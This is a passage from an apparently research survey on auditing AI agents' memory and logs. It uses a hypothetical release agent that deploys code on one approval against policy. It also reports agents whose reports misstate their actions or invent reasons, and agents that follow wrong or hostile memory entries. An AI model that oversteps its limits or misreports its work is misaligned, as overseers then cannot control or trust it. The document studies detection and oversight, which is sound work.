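where M_k is the message history so far, C_k the internal values of the agent software, and T_k the tool calls with their results. A trace is the sequence of events, including model calls, tool calls and timings, and engineers use it to replay what happened and find faults. A reasoning record contains

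R_k = (I_k, O_k, N_k, P_k)

where I_k is the agent's reason for the step, O_k what it concluded from the result, N_k how that conclusion changed its approach, and P_k the version of the plan it was following.

Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct R from S afterwards. Two agents might run the same check with identical tool calls, one because it is working through a list and the other in response to an error message. The model's messages may give the real reason, omit it, or give one that the model made up afterwards.

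This argument is weaker than it seems because the same model fills in the fields of the reasoning record and can make up a reason there too, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge. The record's main advantage is consistency. If every step has a reason in the same place, a company can compare hundreds of tasks, for instance to find out how often its agents change plans after the first step.

### The Agent Execution Record

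The Agent Execution Record is a proposed format that consists of five files per task. The proposal's example is an agent that investigates failed connections to a database running on several machines, or nodes.

| File | Fields | Database example |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | What started the task; versions of the agent, model and prompt; who delegated authority, and its limits; text retrieved into the context | A support ticket; read access to payment monitoring; three retrieved passages |
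| Plans | Each version, its rationale and intended steps, and the step that caused a revision | Version 1 covers four possible causes; after step 2, version 2 concentrates on node 3 |
| Steps | Plan version, intent, tool calls, observation, inference, token counts | Step 2: node 3 isn't accepting connections, so investigate that node |
| Verdict | Conclusion, confidence, supporting steps, rejected alternatives, suggested repairs | Node 3 ran out of memory; steps 2 to 4 support this |
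| Metadata | Duration, cost, whether to keep the record, and a fidelity score | Added after the task |

In step 1 of the example, the agent looks up the database's network name, gets three addresses, and records that all three are "responding". The verdict later cites this step to rule out a network fault because "all nodes reachable", but looking up an address doesn't test whether the machine there responds. A reader can find this error because the tool's output is next to the agent's conclusion. However, the format didn't prevent the error, and citing a step makes the verdict look better supported than it is.

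Vispute and Kadam add three independent logs to check the agent's account of its actions. The logs operate at the transport layer, where commands and data pass between the agent and its tools. The first copies messages to and from tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The second records shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and the third records which files appear, change or disappear. The agent can read these logs but can't modify them.

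After the task, a program called the reconciler compares the agent's reported actions with the steps file. It looks for actions that the agent left out or made up, checks that tool names and inputs match, and produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The reconciler should catch mismatches like one from the paper's own deployment, in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its command had specified Ashburn.

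The check can miss what an agent does through a program it wrote, because the shell log may contain only the command that started the program and not the network requests the program sent. The reconciler also can't determine whether an action was right. In session 15, the release agent could have accurately reported one approval query and one deploy, received a perfect score, and still broken company policy. Vispute and Kadam have described how they plan to evaluate the system but have no results yet, so nobody knows how high typical scores are or how many real errors the check finds.

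They also propose using old records to test new models. In a "mock replay", a new model works through a past task and receives the recorded tool results instead of contacting live systems. The company could replay session 15 to see whether a newer model accepts a single approval. However, there is no recorded result to give the new model if it takes a step the original agent didn't, even a sensible one such as opening the staff handbook.

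### Correcting a memory without losing the evidence

On the Thursday after session 15, the release manager changes "one reviewer suffices" to "two reviewers must approve". People should be able to correct a memory like this, but if the old wording disappears, the company loses the best explanation for Wednesday's deploy. A manager could also make the same edit to hide having granted the exception.

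Systems that keep old versions, such as git, avoid this loss. The question is then who can alter the history.

A version history can show which account changed a line and when, and append-only storage also prevents the agent and ordinary users from changing or deleting existing entries. With either, outsiders have to trust whoever administers the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs that an organisation runs itself. The company could use such a log to settle an internal question about the release agent, but a customer suing the company would have less reason to accept it.

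A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry i)

Here are three entries from session 15, with invented hashes of three characters instead of the usual 64:

```
1  Approval query returned 1      previous 000   hash 7c1
2  Deploy command succeeded       previous 7c1   hash e09
3  Sent "Review approved"         previous e09   hash 4b7
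```

If someone changes the first entry to "returned 2", its hash changes from 7c1 to, say, 93a. Entry 2 still contains 7c1, so a check finds the mismatch. The forger can hide the change by recalculating the hashes of all three entries, which takes a computer almost no time. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because no later entry refers to it. A chain alone therefore proves that the entries are consistent with each other, but not that they are the original ones.

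That requires keeping a hash where the forger can't reach it. If the company had sent 4b7 to an outside auditor on Wednesday, the auditor could compare it with the end of the chain and notice either change. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which approves or rejects agents' tool calls, can supply its latest hash for storage elsewhere. Kodathala notes that without an outside copy, nobody could detect a complete rewrite by someone with full access.

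Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine positions, but not at the final entry. It detected no forks, in which someone keeps two versions of a log with the same beginning and shows each to different people. These results assume that the forger doesn't recalculate the later hashes, because a forger who did would avoid detection at every position.

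They add two protections. The first is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of 100 events in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash represents the whole group. In the test, this caught changes to the final entry. It also lets the company prove that one deploy belongs to a group by disclosing about seven hashes, without revealing the other 99 events. The second protection is publishing a hash for each group on a public blockchain, and only this detected the forks.

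Publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Events since the last published hash can still be tampered with, a gap of about 100 seconds if the agent produces one event per second. Many companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a hash chain with write-once storage for internal audits, and consider a public chain useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper.

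A company may have to remove content from a log, such as a customer's personal data. Deleting the whole entry would break the hash chain, so Kodathala's gateway uses logged redaction, which erases the encrypted content but keeps the entry and adds a new one recording the redaction. The chain remains valid because its hashes cover a digest (a hash) of the content, not the stored content itself. Readers can still verify from the log that the gateway made a decision, what the decision was and that someone removed the content, but they can no longer check whether the decision made sense.

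The same approach works for the release manager's correction. The system would save the old memory file under its hash and add a log entry with the old hash, the new hash, the manager's name and the time. The record of Wednesday's deploy would refer to the old version, and records of later deploys would refer to the new one. The manager could correct the rule, and the company could still reconstruct why the agent had followed the wrong one. Like Zep's links to sources, this history would not ensure that an entry is accurate.

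### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and systems connected with products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. An agent that only deploys billing software would normally be in neither group.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

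For other systems, the Act doesn't specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. Article 12 doesn't mention an agent's reasons or memory, and it doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change these periods. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

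A six-month log of tool calls may not be enough to explain an agent's behaviour if other records are kept for less time. Anthropic's hosted service, for example, guarantees to keep old versions of a memory for only 30 days. A deployer could have a complete list of actions from four months ago but no copy of the memory that influenced them, unless the log also includes what the agent read.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly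 afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

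## What a reader can learn by inspecting the records

Inspecting an agent's memory gives people control only if the record is complete, they can understand it, and they find what is wrong when they read it. People often call a memory inspectable if they can open it, but that alone does not guarantee any of these three separate conditions.

Suppose the release manager had opened deploys.md on the Tuesday between sessions 14 and 15. The file was complete if the agent kept no other notes about deploys, and the line "one reviewer suffices to approve a deploy" is easy to understand. The manager would probably have noticed that "until Monday" was missing, having granted the exception only days earlier. An engineer who had joined the month before could have read the same line and taken it for company policy. Whether the file meets the third condition therefore depends on what the reader knows.

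### Memory that people cannot read

Many agents store their memories as text and find them through a separate index of embeddings. A person can read the text but not the embeddings. This matters little if software rebuilds the index after every edit. Otherwise, if the index has its own copy of the text, the agent can retrieve a line that someone has already corrected. Even with an up-to-date index, a reader would need a log of the retrieval step to find out which lines the agent received in a session.

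Compaction, which shortens a session's history, can produce a record that nobody outside the provider can read. OpenAI returns the shortened history as an encrypted item, which its guide calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer's software sends the item back with the next request. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, describes a similar service in *Context Compaction*. Its encrypted item preserves system prompts, attached files, earlier reasoning and a condensed record of the conversation. Developers must not parse or edit the item, but they can store it in their own databases and send it back later, so it can also serve as memory between sessions.

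Some of the history may stay readable. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes an earlier version of the company's guide, in which the user's messages stayed word for word and the encrypted item replaced the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Under that version, the manager's "until Monday" would have been readable after compaction in session 14, but the agent's conclusion from it would not. A developer who keeps the full transcript still has the evidence of what happened, but nobody can check which parts of it the agent carried forward.

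Providers don't have to do it this way. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary written by Claude, and developers can replace the prompt that produces it. The default prompt in an older guide, Anthropic's *Compaction*, asks for "anything that would be helpful", including the state of the task, next steps and lessons. A company could add the end date of every permission to that list. Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction*, a proposal for a standard that connects coding agents to editors, includes an optional field for an unencrypted summary that users can read. The summary should faithfully represent what the agent retains, but if the agent itself receives an encrypted item, users have to trust that it does.

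A readable summary can still be incomplete. *KVMem* (2026) explains why with a short argument. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because C discards information, two different histories can have the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

One record might contain "one approval is enough until Monday" and another "one approval is enough from now on". If both are summarized as "one approval is enough", neither the agent nor a person can tell from the summary whether the rule expires on Monday. In a test of Anthropic's compaction service with 15,000 items, *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) used a control experiment to trace later errors to information lost in this way. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary also restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

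Training can change an agent's behaviour without adding anything to its records. If the company trained its release agent further on transcripts of past deploys, including session 15, the habit of accepting one approval could end up in the model's parameters. The memory files would not show the habit, and the manager could not find it by reading the parameters. The manager would have to suspect the problem first and then test for it, for instance by asking the agent to deploy a program with one approval in a test environment.

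Some memory systems store readable entries but use a trained model to choose what to keep. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one called Mem-T, which relies on a small model trained to manage memory. A person can read the entries Mem-T has stored but not its criteria for keeping them, which are in the model's parameters.

### How much a memory store contains

Mem-T was one of five set-ups in the MemAudit benchmark, which measures how much someone could work out about a user from an agent's memory. Ma and colleagues created 50 simulated users with 31 hidden traits each, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affects the user's decisions. For each trait, they generated a task on a related topic that did not state the trait. A model that saw only the task rejected or rewrote any wording that gave the trait away. A language model then played the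 user and asked the agent for help with all 31 tasks, while revealing evidence of the traits.

Another model then tried to reconstruct every trait from the agent's memory, once with the full store and once with only the five entries that the system's own search returned. A judging model graded each attempt from 0 to 1. The table gives the average grades and the approximate amount of text that each system stored per user.

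| Set-up | Full store | Top five entries | Text stored per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | – | None |
| Every message word for word, with embedding search | 0.624 | 0.503 | 106,000 characters |
| A-MEM | 0.611 | 0.540 | 47,000 characters |
| Mem0 (2025 design) | 0.613 | 0.473 | 42,000 characters |
| Mem-T | 0.130 | 0.465 | 478,000 characters |

All five set-ups, including the one without memory, completed all but one or two of the 1,550 tasks. Ma and colleagues conclude that good assistance and recoverable memory are separate abilities. The gap between the two here is largely due to the tasks. Each was a self-contained request, and the simulated user supplied the necessary details during the conversation, so the agent could do well without remembering anything. Memory makes a large difference on tasks that build on one another, such as those in the benchmark that Du cites. Still,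 an operator can't judge a memory by whether the work gets done, so the successful deploy at the end of session 15 doesn't show that the agent's memory was sound.

The word-for-word store kept every message and still scored only 0.624. Ma and colleagues attribute 481 of its failures to memory, meaning that the user had disclosed the evidence but the reading model didn't reconstruct the trait. Because the store was complete, either the reading model failed to draw the right conclusion from the messages or the evidence was never there. When people checked 30 cases labelled as memory failures across the benchmark, they confirmed the disclosure in 22. A score of about 0.62 is therefore closer to a ceiling for this reading model than a measure of missing information. By that standard, A-MEM and Mem0 lost very little, with less than half the text.

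Search loses more. With only the top five entries, the word-for-word store's score fell by 0.12 and Mem0's by 0.14. A person who reads the whole memory can therefore wrongly assume that the agent sees all of it. The release manager might find "every deploy needs two approvals" in the store and be satisfied, although the line ranks sixth in the agent's search and never reaches its context.

Mem-T's low score with the full store has a different cause. Its memory was too long for the context window of the model that had to read it, so Ma and colleagues don't compare this score with the others. After 31 short conversations, the memory was 478,000 characters long, about the length of a novel. People are unlikely to read that much to check an agent's notes, however clear each entry is.

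Past events were the hardest traits to recover. The three systems with usable full-store results scored between 0.42 and 0.45 on them, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 on preferences about how the assistant should help. Users often state such preferences outright, but an event matters because of its circumstances and consequences, which a system can leave out when it stores the event. For example, the release agent stored the number of approvals but not the fact that the reviewer was on leave, which explained the number.

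The users in these results were simulated, and a model read their records. A person who knows the user might infer more from them or give up sooner.

### Whether the history supports a memory

A memory can also contain more than anyone told the agent, as the line about reviewers did. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) introduces DerivAudit, which detects this by checking a memory against the conversations that came before it. Later conversations don't count, even if they confirm the memory. Other memories don't count either, since they may come from the same mistake.

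The method splits a memory m into everything that must be true for the whole to be true, including the relations between facts and qualifications such as timing. Liu and Zhao call these parts obligations, O(m). Given some evidence E, the result is

Y(m, E) = 1 if E supports every obligation in O(m), and 0 otherwise.

"The user moved to Boston because of the new job", for example, needs evidence that the user moved to Boston, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. In the release agent's case, the manager's message supports the number of reviewers but not wording that applies to every deploy at any time, so the line fails.

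Many systems attach sources to a memory, which a reader can use to check it. Liu and Zhao tested whether these sources are sufficient, using 400 unedited memories, 200 from each of two collections of long conversations. They judged each memory first with only its attached sources, then with up to 12 more passages found by keyword search in the earlier history. The attached sources were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. The additional passages supported about 60% of those memories in both collections, so a reader who deleted every memory that its own sources didn't support would have lost many sound ones.

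Sources can also make an unsupported memory look accurate. In one of Liu and Zhao's examples, a user named Sharon Brown hopes to found a sports academy and separately mentions having a supportive social network. The agent stored that Brown was actively building the academy with the network's support. A reader who followed the links would find mentions of both the academy and the network, and could easily miss that Brown only hoped to found the academy and that nobody had said the network was helping with it.

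After the wider search, 17% of the memories in one collection and 21% in the other still lacked support. Models assigned most of these labels, but people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. A keyword search can miss evidence, so Liu and Zhao left cases unresolved when the search seemed to be the problem. Of the 391 memories with a clear label, 78 were unsupported or contradicted.

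Having a model check each memory before it is stored would save people much of this work, but the three models Liu and Zhao tried were poor at it. Depending on the model and the method, they accepted 59% to 90% of the 78 bad memories. Showing the models more history helped them keep good memories whose sources were incomplete, but it also made two of the three accept more bad ones. True details often help make a false memory convincing. In a separate experiment with constructed examples, the models accepted 65% to 88% of false memories when the history contained details from which they could plausibly have been built. When Liu and Zhao replaced those details with irrelevant passages, the models accepted 0% to 10%.

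More detailed checking caused the opposite error, rejecting valid memories. Liu and Zhao asked the models to verify four additional details, all of them true, without changing the memory. Gemma's acceptance rate for these valid memories fell from 93% to under 3%, while Qwen's went from 99% to 98%. All three models tested are open-weight and well behind the current best, so stronger models may do better.

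A memory that passes inspection can still become inaccurate later. When Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rounds of rewriting, the share with altered timing rose from 8% to 70% by the fourth round for Gemma, and from 7% to 91% for Qwen. The writing conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting alone may not explain the whole increase. Still, a reader who approved a memory last month has reason to check it again if the system has condensed it since.

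### What people notice when they review an agent's work

Studies of people reading agents' records have been small and have mostly dealt with logs and reasoning rather than memory files. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and the second. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and displays a trace of its actions, with screenshots and summaries.

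In the first study, participants used the agent for three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct figure. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

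The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when given a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may account for part of the difference. Participants explained that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. The steps in session 15 would also have seemed reasonable.

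In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full trace, linked each item to its evidence, and compared this version with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each version, two right and two wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) with the ordinary display to 77% (37 of 48) with the new one. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version. The small gain came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

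Confidence changed more. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the new one. They also identified wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. These estimates are very uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on overall accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for the change in confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero.

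The checklist's design may have contributed to the false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the entries by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A release checklist built this way would have shown a tick next to "required approvals obtained". The participants had a browser and about five minutes per task, and many redid the task themselves. People are unlikely to do this for every task in ordinary work.

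Readers' attention also limits what they learn from the records. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that searches and copies spreadsheets. The engineers read carefully while the agent planned. Once it began to produce code, two of them looked away from the screen until it had a result or a question. Afterwards, none could correctly state how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. All four engineers came from one company and did a single task. Counting functions is also a weak test of supervision, because an engineer can check a script well without knowing the number. But the observations fit the results of a larger survey by some of the same researchers.

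*Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 36 people, 26 from a technology company and 10 from a university, and interviewed four of them afterwards. Participants valued seeing an agent's reasoning but often found it too long or too technical, and one compared it to the agent "talking to itself". They typically turned to the reasoning when the result looked wrong. This saves effort when errors are visible in the result, as when a program crashes. It does not help with an error like the one in session 15, where the new billing version worked and the only fault was in how the agent had decided to deploy it.

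Experienced users describe similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 16 of whom used agents several times a week. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and reviewed the results with four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
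- They skimmed outputs, reasons and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

The last shortcut is the most worrying for control, because readers check least where they are least able to notice an error. The others can be sensible. A good set of tests may find more faults than a tired person reading code, and one developer argued that people should focus on reviewing the tests. How well skimming works depends on the quality of the text, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) raises the question of how much an agent's summary contains in the first place.

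One developer who worked on a larger system reported reading and approving every line rather than relying on shortcuts. The interviews were self-reports, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents now often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which leaves much more to review.

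A shorter, better-chosen record may help more than a fuller one. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitors that search long runs for important choices the user never saw and locate the evidence for them. These choices include assumptions that filled a gap in the instructions. The agent made one such choice in session 15. If its final message had included "assumed that one approval is enough", the engineer would have had a single fact to look up in the handbook.

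## Whether editing a memory changes what the agent does

Correcting a line in an agent's memory doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on the correction. The release manager could change the line in deploys.md to "two reviewers must approve every deploy" before session 15, and the agent might still deploy with one approval.

An effective edit changes the agent's behaviour as the edited text says, and changes nothing else. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, express a similar requirement formally. Let B(q, M) stand for what the agent does with request q when its memory is M, and let M′ be the memory after the edit. If the edit bears on q, B(q, M′) should follow the new text. If it doesn't,

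B(q, M′) = B(q, M)

For the release agent, an effective edit would have these results:

| Request | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a change with one approval | Deploys | Stops and asks for a second approval |
| Deploy a change with two approvals | Deploys | Deploys |
| Restart the test server | Restarts it | Restarts it |

An agent that began to demand two approvals for restarting the test server would pass on the first row and fail on the third.

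Unintended effects of a memory edit have to be judged by what the agent does, because its wording can vary harmlessly. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes a test with two fictional projects, Cedar and Birch, in which new evidence affected only Cedar. Some updates rewrote the whole memory and others only Cedar's part. All of them preserved the tested facts about both projects, although a full rewrite could reword the entry for Birch. Fresh agents then worked from the saved memories. Of 28 results, 17 passed a strict check of the output and 22 passed a check of the practical consequences. The five results that passed only the second check used a different label for an action with the same effect.

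### Replacing the notes and rerunning the task

The basic way to test whether memory affects behaviour is to keep the task and the model fixed, replace the memory, and compare the outcomes. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* with a small model they had trained to keep notes in files. Its tasks involved shopping over six sessions, repairing software, researching questions and building machine-learning models. When a task outgrew the context window, the harness cleared the window and the agent had to continue from its notes.

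At the first such point in each run, Luo and colleagues made three copies of the run. The first kept its notes, the second had empty note files, and the third had notes of similar length from another task of the same kind. Everything else was the same, including the state of the task, the agent's other files and the number of steps it had left.

Blanking the notes cut the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and replacing them with another task's notes cut it by 11.5 points. Both changes reduced success in all four kinds of task. Blanking caused its largest drop, 29.4 points, in shopping tasks, and swapping caused its largest, 16.7 points, in research tasks.

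The comparison with blank notes measures the effect of the text alone, since the agent could still open and write the same files. The comparison with swapped notes shows that the text has to be about the current task, because the agent still had notes of a normal length and form. Swapped notes could also mislead the agent, so the 11.5-point difference combines the loss of correct information with any harm from wrong information. The agent did slightly worse with blank notes than with swapped ones, perhaps because notes from a similar task include some generally useful advice, but the 2.6-point gap may be chance.

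Emptying the memory files isolates the effect of their contents better than removing the files does. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues restricted the trained agent to a single memory file, and its success rate on shopping tasks fell from 97.1% to zero. The agent kept trying to write to other files, so the drop reflects a disrupted routine as well as missing information.

These results show that later success can depend on notes, at least in an agent trained to rely on them within a single task. They are weaker evidence of what the release manager's edit would do, because it changes one line in a memory that lasts for months.

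### Changing a single sentence

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested changes of about that size on six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, and their search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Each agent had either no memory or a short one, usually a single sentence. Across 3,000 trials, Hagar compared each answer given with a memory to one given without it, using the same model, question and order of articles.

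The memory "The user likes to read [publisher]" had the largest effect. It raised the share of answers that cited the publisher among their first three sources by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. With GPT-6 Luna, for instance, the share for right-leaning publishers rose from 8% to 58%.

To check whether adding any sentence would change the agents' behavior, Hagar included an irrelevant memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." Averaged over the six models, it had no detectable effect on any outcome, which suggests that the content of the other memories caused the changes. Two individual models did shift, with Claude Opus 5.5 citing more right-leaning sources and Claude Fable 5.1 citing the right-leaning publisher among its first three sources 20 points more often. With six models and five outcomes, chance alone would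 produce one or two results like these. An operator who tries an edit a few times on one model could easily mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect of the edit.

One memory described the user as distrusting the mainstream media and developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. With this memory, the agents' citations moved to the political right. As an unrequested side effect, the share of answers citing articles that contained misinformation or conspiracy theories also rose by 6.3 percentage points, though some of these citations may have been critical of the articles. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for much of the increase, going from 24% of answers to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. The same memory can therefore be harmless with one model but not with another, so a company that changes models should repeat its checks.

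Some memories had little effect. In Hagar's main comparison, "The user identifies as a Democrat" shifted citations to the left by an amount indistinguishable from zero. Choosing sources is also an open-ended task, so a preference can easily change which ones the agent picks. A memory about approvals may have less influence, because there is a right answer and the agent may have other reasons for what it does.

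### The compliance trap

An agent that readily follows its memory makes correct edits effective and wrong entries expensive. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, measured the expense with agents that carry out tasks on websites. They gave the agents short passages of advice, some of it wrong. The wrong advice mentioned real buttons and pages, and following it led to a plausible but incorrect result. Chen and colleagues divide what happens next into three stages:

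- **Entry:** the memory changes the first action it can affect.
- **Propagation:** the change carries over into later actions.
- **Recovery:** the agent returns to a correct path.

To study these stages, they made the advice visible only at the first step, at every step, or only after the first few steps. The table shows the results when wrong advice was visible at every step, on 77 tasks from the WebArena benchmark. A judging model decided whether each agent's first action followed the advice. The success rates with and without the memory both cover only the tasks where it did.

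| Model | Followed the advice at the first step | Success without memory | Success with wrong memory | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

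The intervals for the three smallest losses include zero, so the damage is clear only for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 27B. The losses are also probably larger than they would be on ordinary tasks, since Chen and colleagues picked the 77 tasks because memory changed the outcome for at least one of the two Qwen models.

MemTrapBench is a set of 231 new tasks on which four of the models were tested. Wrong advice at every step cut success by 9.5 to 26.0 points, while advice from an unrelated task changed it by less than 3 points. On tasks where the wrong advice changed the first action, the interval for the loss excluded zero for all four models. Correct advice raised success by 25 to 31 points, so the agents could also benefit from memory.

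The new tasks also show more clearly why wrong advice hurts stronger agents more, even when they follow it about as often as weaker agents do. Wrong advice reduced Qwen3.5 9B's success from 10.8% to 1.3%, and Qwen3.5 27B's from 22.5% to 1.3%. An agent that follows wrong advice usually fails, however capable it is. Stronger agents have more successes to lose because weaker agents would have failed most of those tasks anyway. The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that stronger agents follow wrong advice more often.

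Agents rarely recovered from wrong advice. When it diverted the two Qwen models on WebArena, they returned to the path they had taken without memory in 7% to 15% of cases, compared with 27% to 42% when the advice was helpful. In one group of MemTrapBench tasks, the website displayed an explicit correction and the memory contained an instruction to ignore it. Success still fell by 3.6 to 25 points. In session 15, the release agent received no correction because the deploy tool accepted a single approval.

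One remedy is to put a warning label on the memory, as OpenHands already does. Chen and colleagues added an instruction to verify the advice before acting. With Qwen3.5 27B, this reduced the damage from wrong advice by 17.2 points but also reduced the gain from correct advice by 11.0 points. A label like this would probably weaken the release manager's correction as well as the original mistake. Moving the advice from the system prompt to the end of each web page changed the damage by no more than half a point.

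Another approach was to run each task without memory and retry with helpful advice only after a failure. With Qwen3.5 27B on WebArena, the success rate was 50.6%, compared with 41.6% when the agent always had the advice. On MemTrapBench, the advantage was only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The method depends on noticing the failure, but session 15 looked like a success. All five models are well behind the current best, so newer models may have different rates. A hostile edit could exploit the same compliance.

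### Memories that are false in a new situation

The line about reviewers was wrong on Wednesday because the situation had changed. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false memory" for beliefs that an agent draws from its memory and applies where they no longer hold. The paper distinguishes three sources. An agent may have learned an accidental pattern, such as treating every message with the word "Urgent!" as high priority. It may have moved to a different environment, like a driving system trained in the US and used in the UK. Or its memory may conflict with what the model learned in training, for example when a company gives its older software versions higher numbers.

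One test for false memory keeps the memory fixed and changes the situation. In one experiment, the memory contained six film reviews, and every positive one had the tag "[!]". The agent then had to judge a negative review with the same tag. If it called the review positive, it had learned to rely on the tag. Luo and colleagues instead kept the situation fixed and changed the memory. An operator needs both kinds of test, because an edited rule has to work in cases other than the one that prompted the edit.

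Tran and colleagues' method, FAME, examines the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally before it answers, rather than relying on the answers themselves. It measures how these states shift when the situation changes. FAME scored 76% to 97% at telling false memories from sound ones, where 50% is no better than guessing. The model's confidence in its answers scored only 50% to 68%, so a confident answer is poor evidence that an edit has worked.

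The main experiments used a model with only about 3 billion parameters, and operators of commercial models usually can't see hidden states, but they can still run the same kind of test with ordinary requests. They should look for old examples as well as old rules, because Tran and colleagues found that the model was more likely to follow a misleading pattern when it was given more examples of it. If the release agent's memory also describes ten successful deploys with one approval each, correcting the rule alone may not be enough.

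### How an edit fails

**An edit can load too late to change what the agent does.** In Hermes, for example, a correction doesn't reach the agent until the next session. Even when the agent receives the new text at once, its earlier conclusions may still be in the context. If the release agent has already written "one approval is sufficient" in its plan, correcting deploys.md doesn't remove that sentence.

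Editing a memory may not fully change an agent's decision if the model reuses values it computed from the old text. Many systems store these values to save time. In an experiment from *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), researchers changed one field in a stored memory and recomputed only the values for that field. A Llama model's decision moved only 0.55 of the way to what the new field implied, because the values for the later text still reflected the old field. Recomputing those as well raised the figure to 0.94. This problem affects systems that edit the stored values directly. A harness avoids it by sending the full corrected text for fresh processing.

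**A copy of the old rule may remain** in a summary, a linked note or a second file. Meng and colleagues count an update as failed if the search ranks the old record above the new one, and a deletion as failed if the search still returns the deleted record. Their program, U-Fuzz, looks for such failures by changing memories or requests and comparing the results. When it changed only memories, it found an average of 27 distinct failures in Mem0, 27 in MemOS, 48 in A-MEM and 51 in Graphiti, with 8,000 runs on each system. These counts don't measure how common the failures are, because U-Fuzz deliberately looks for new behaviour.

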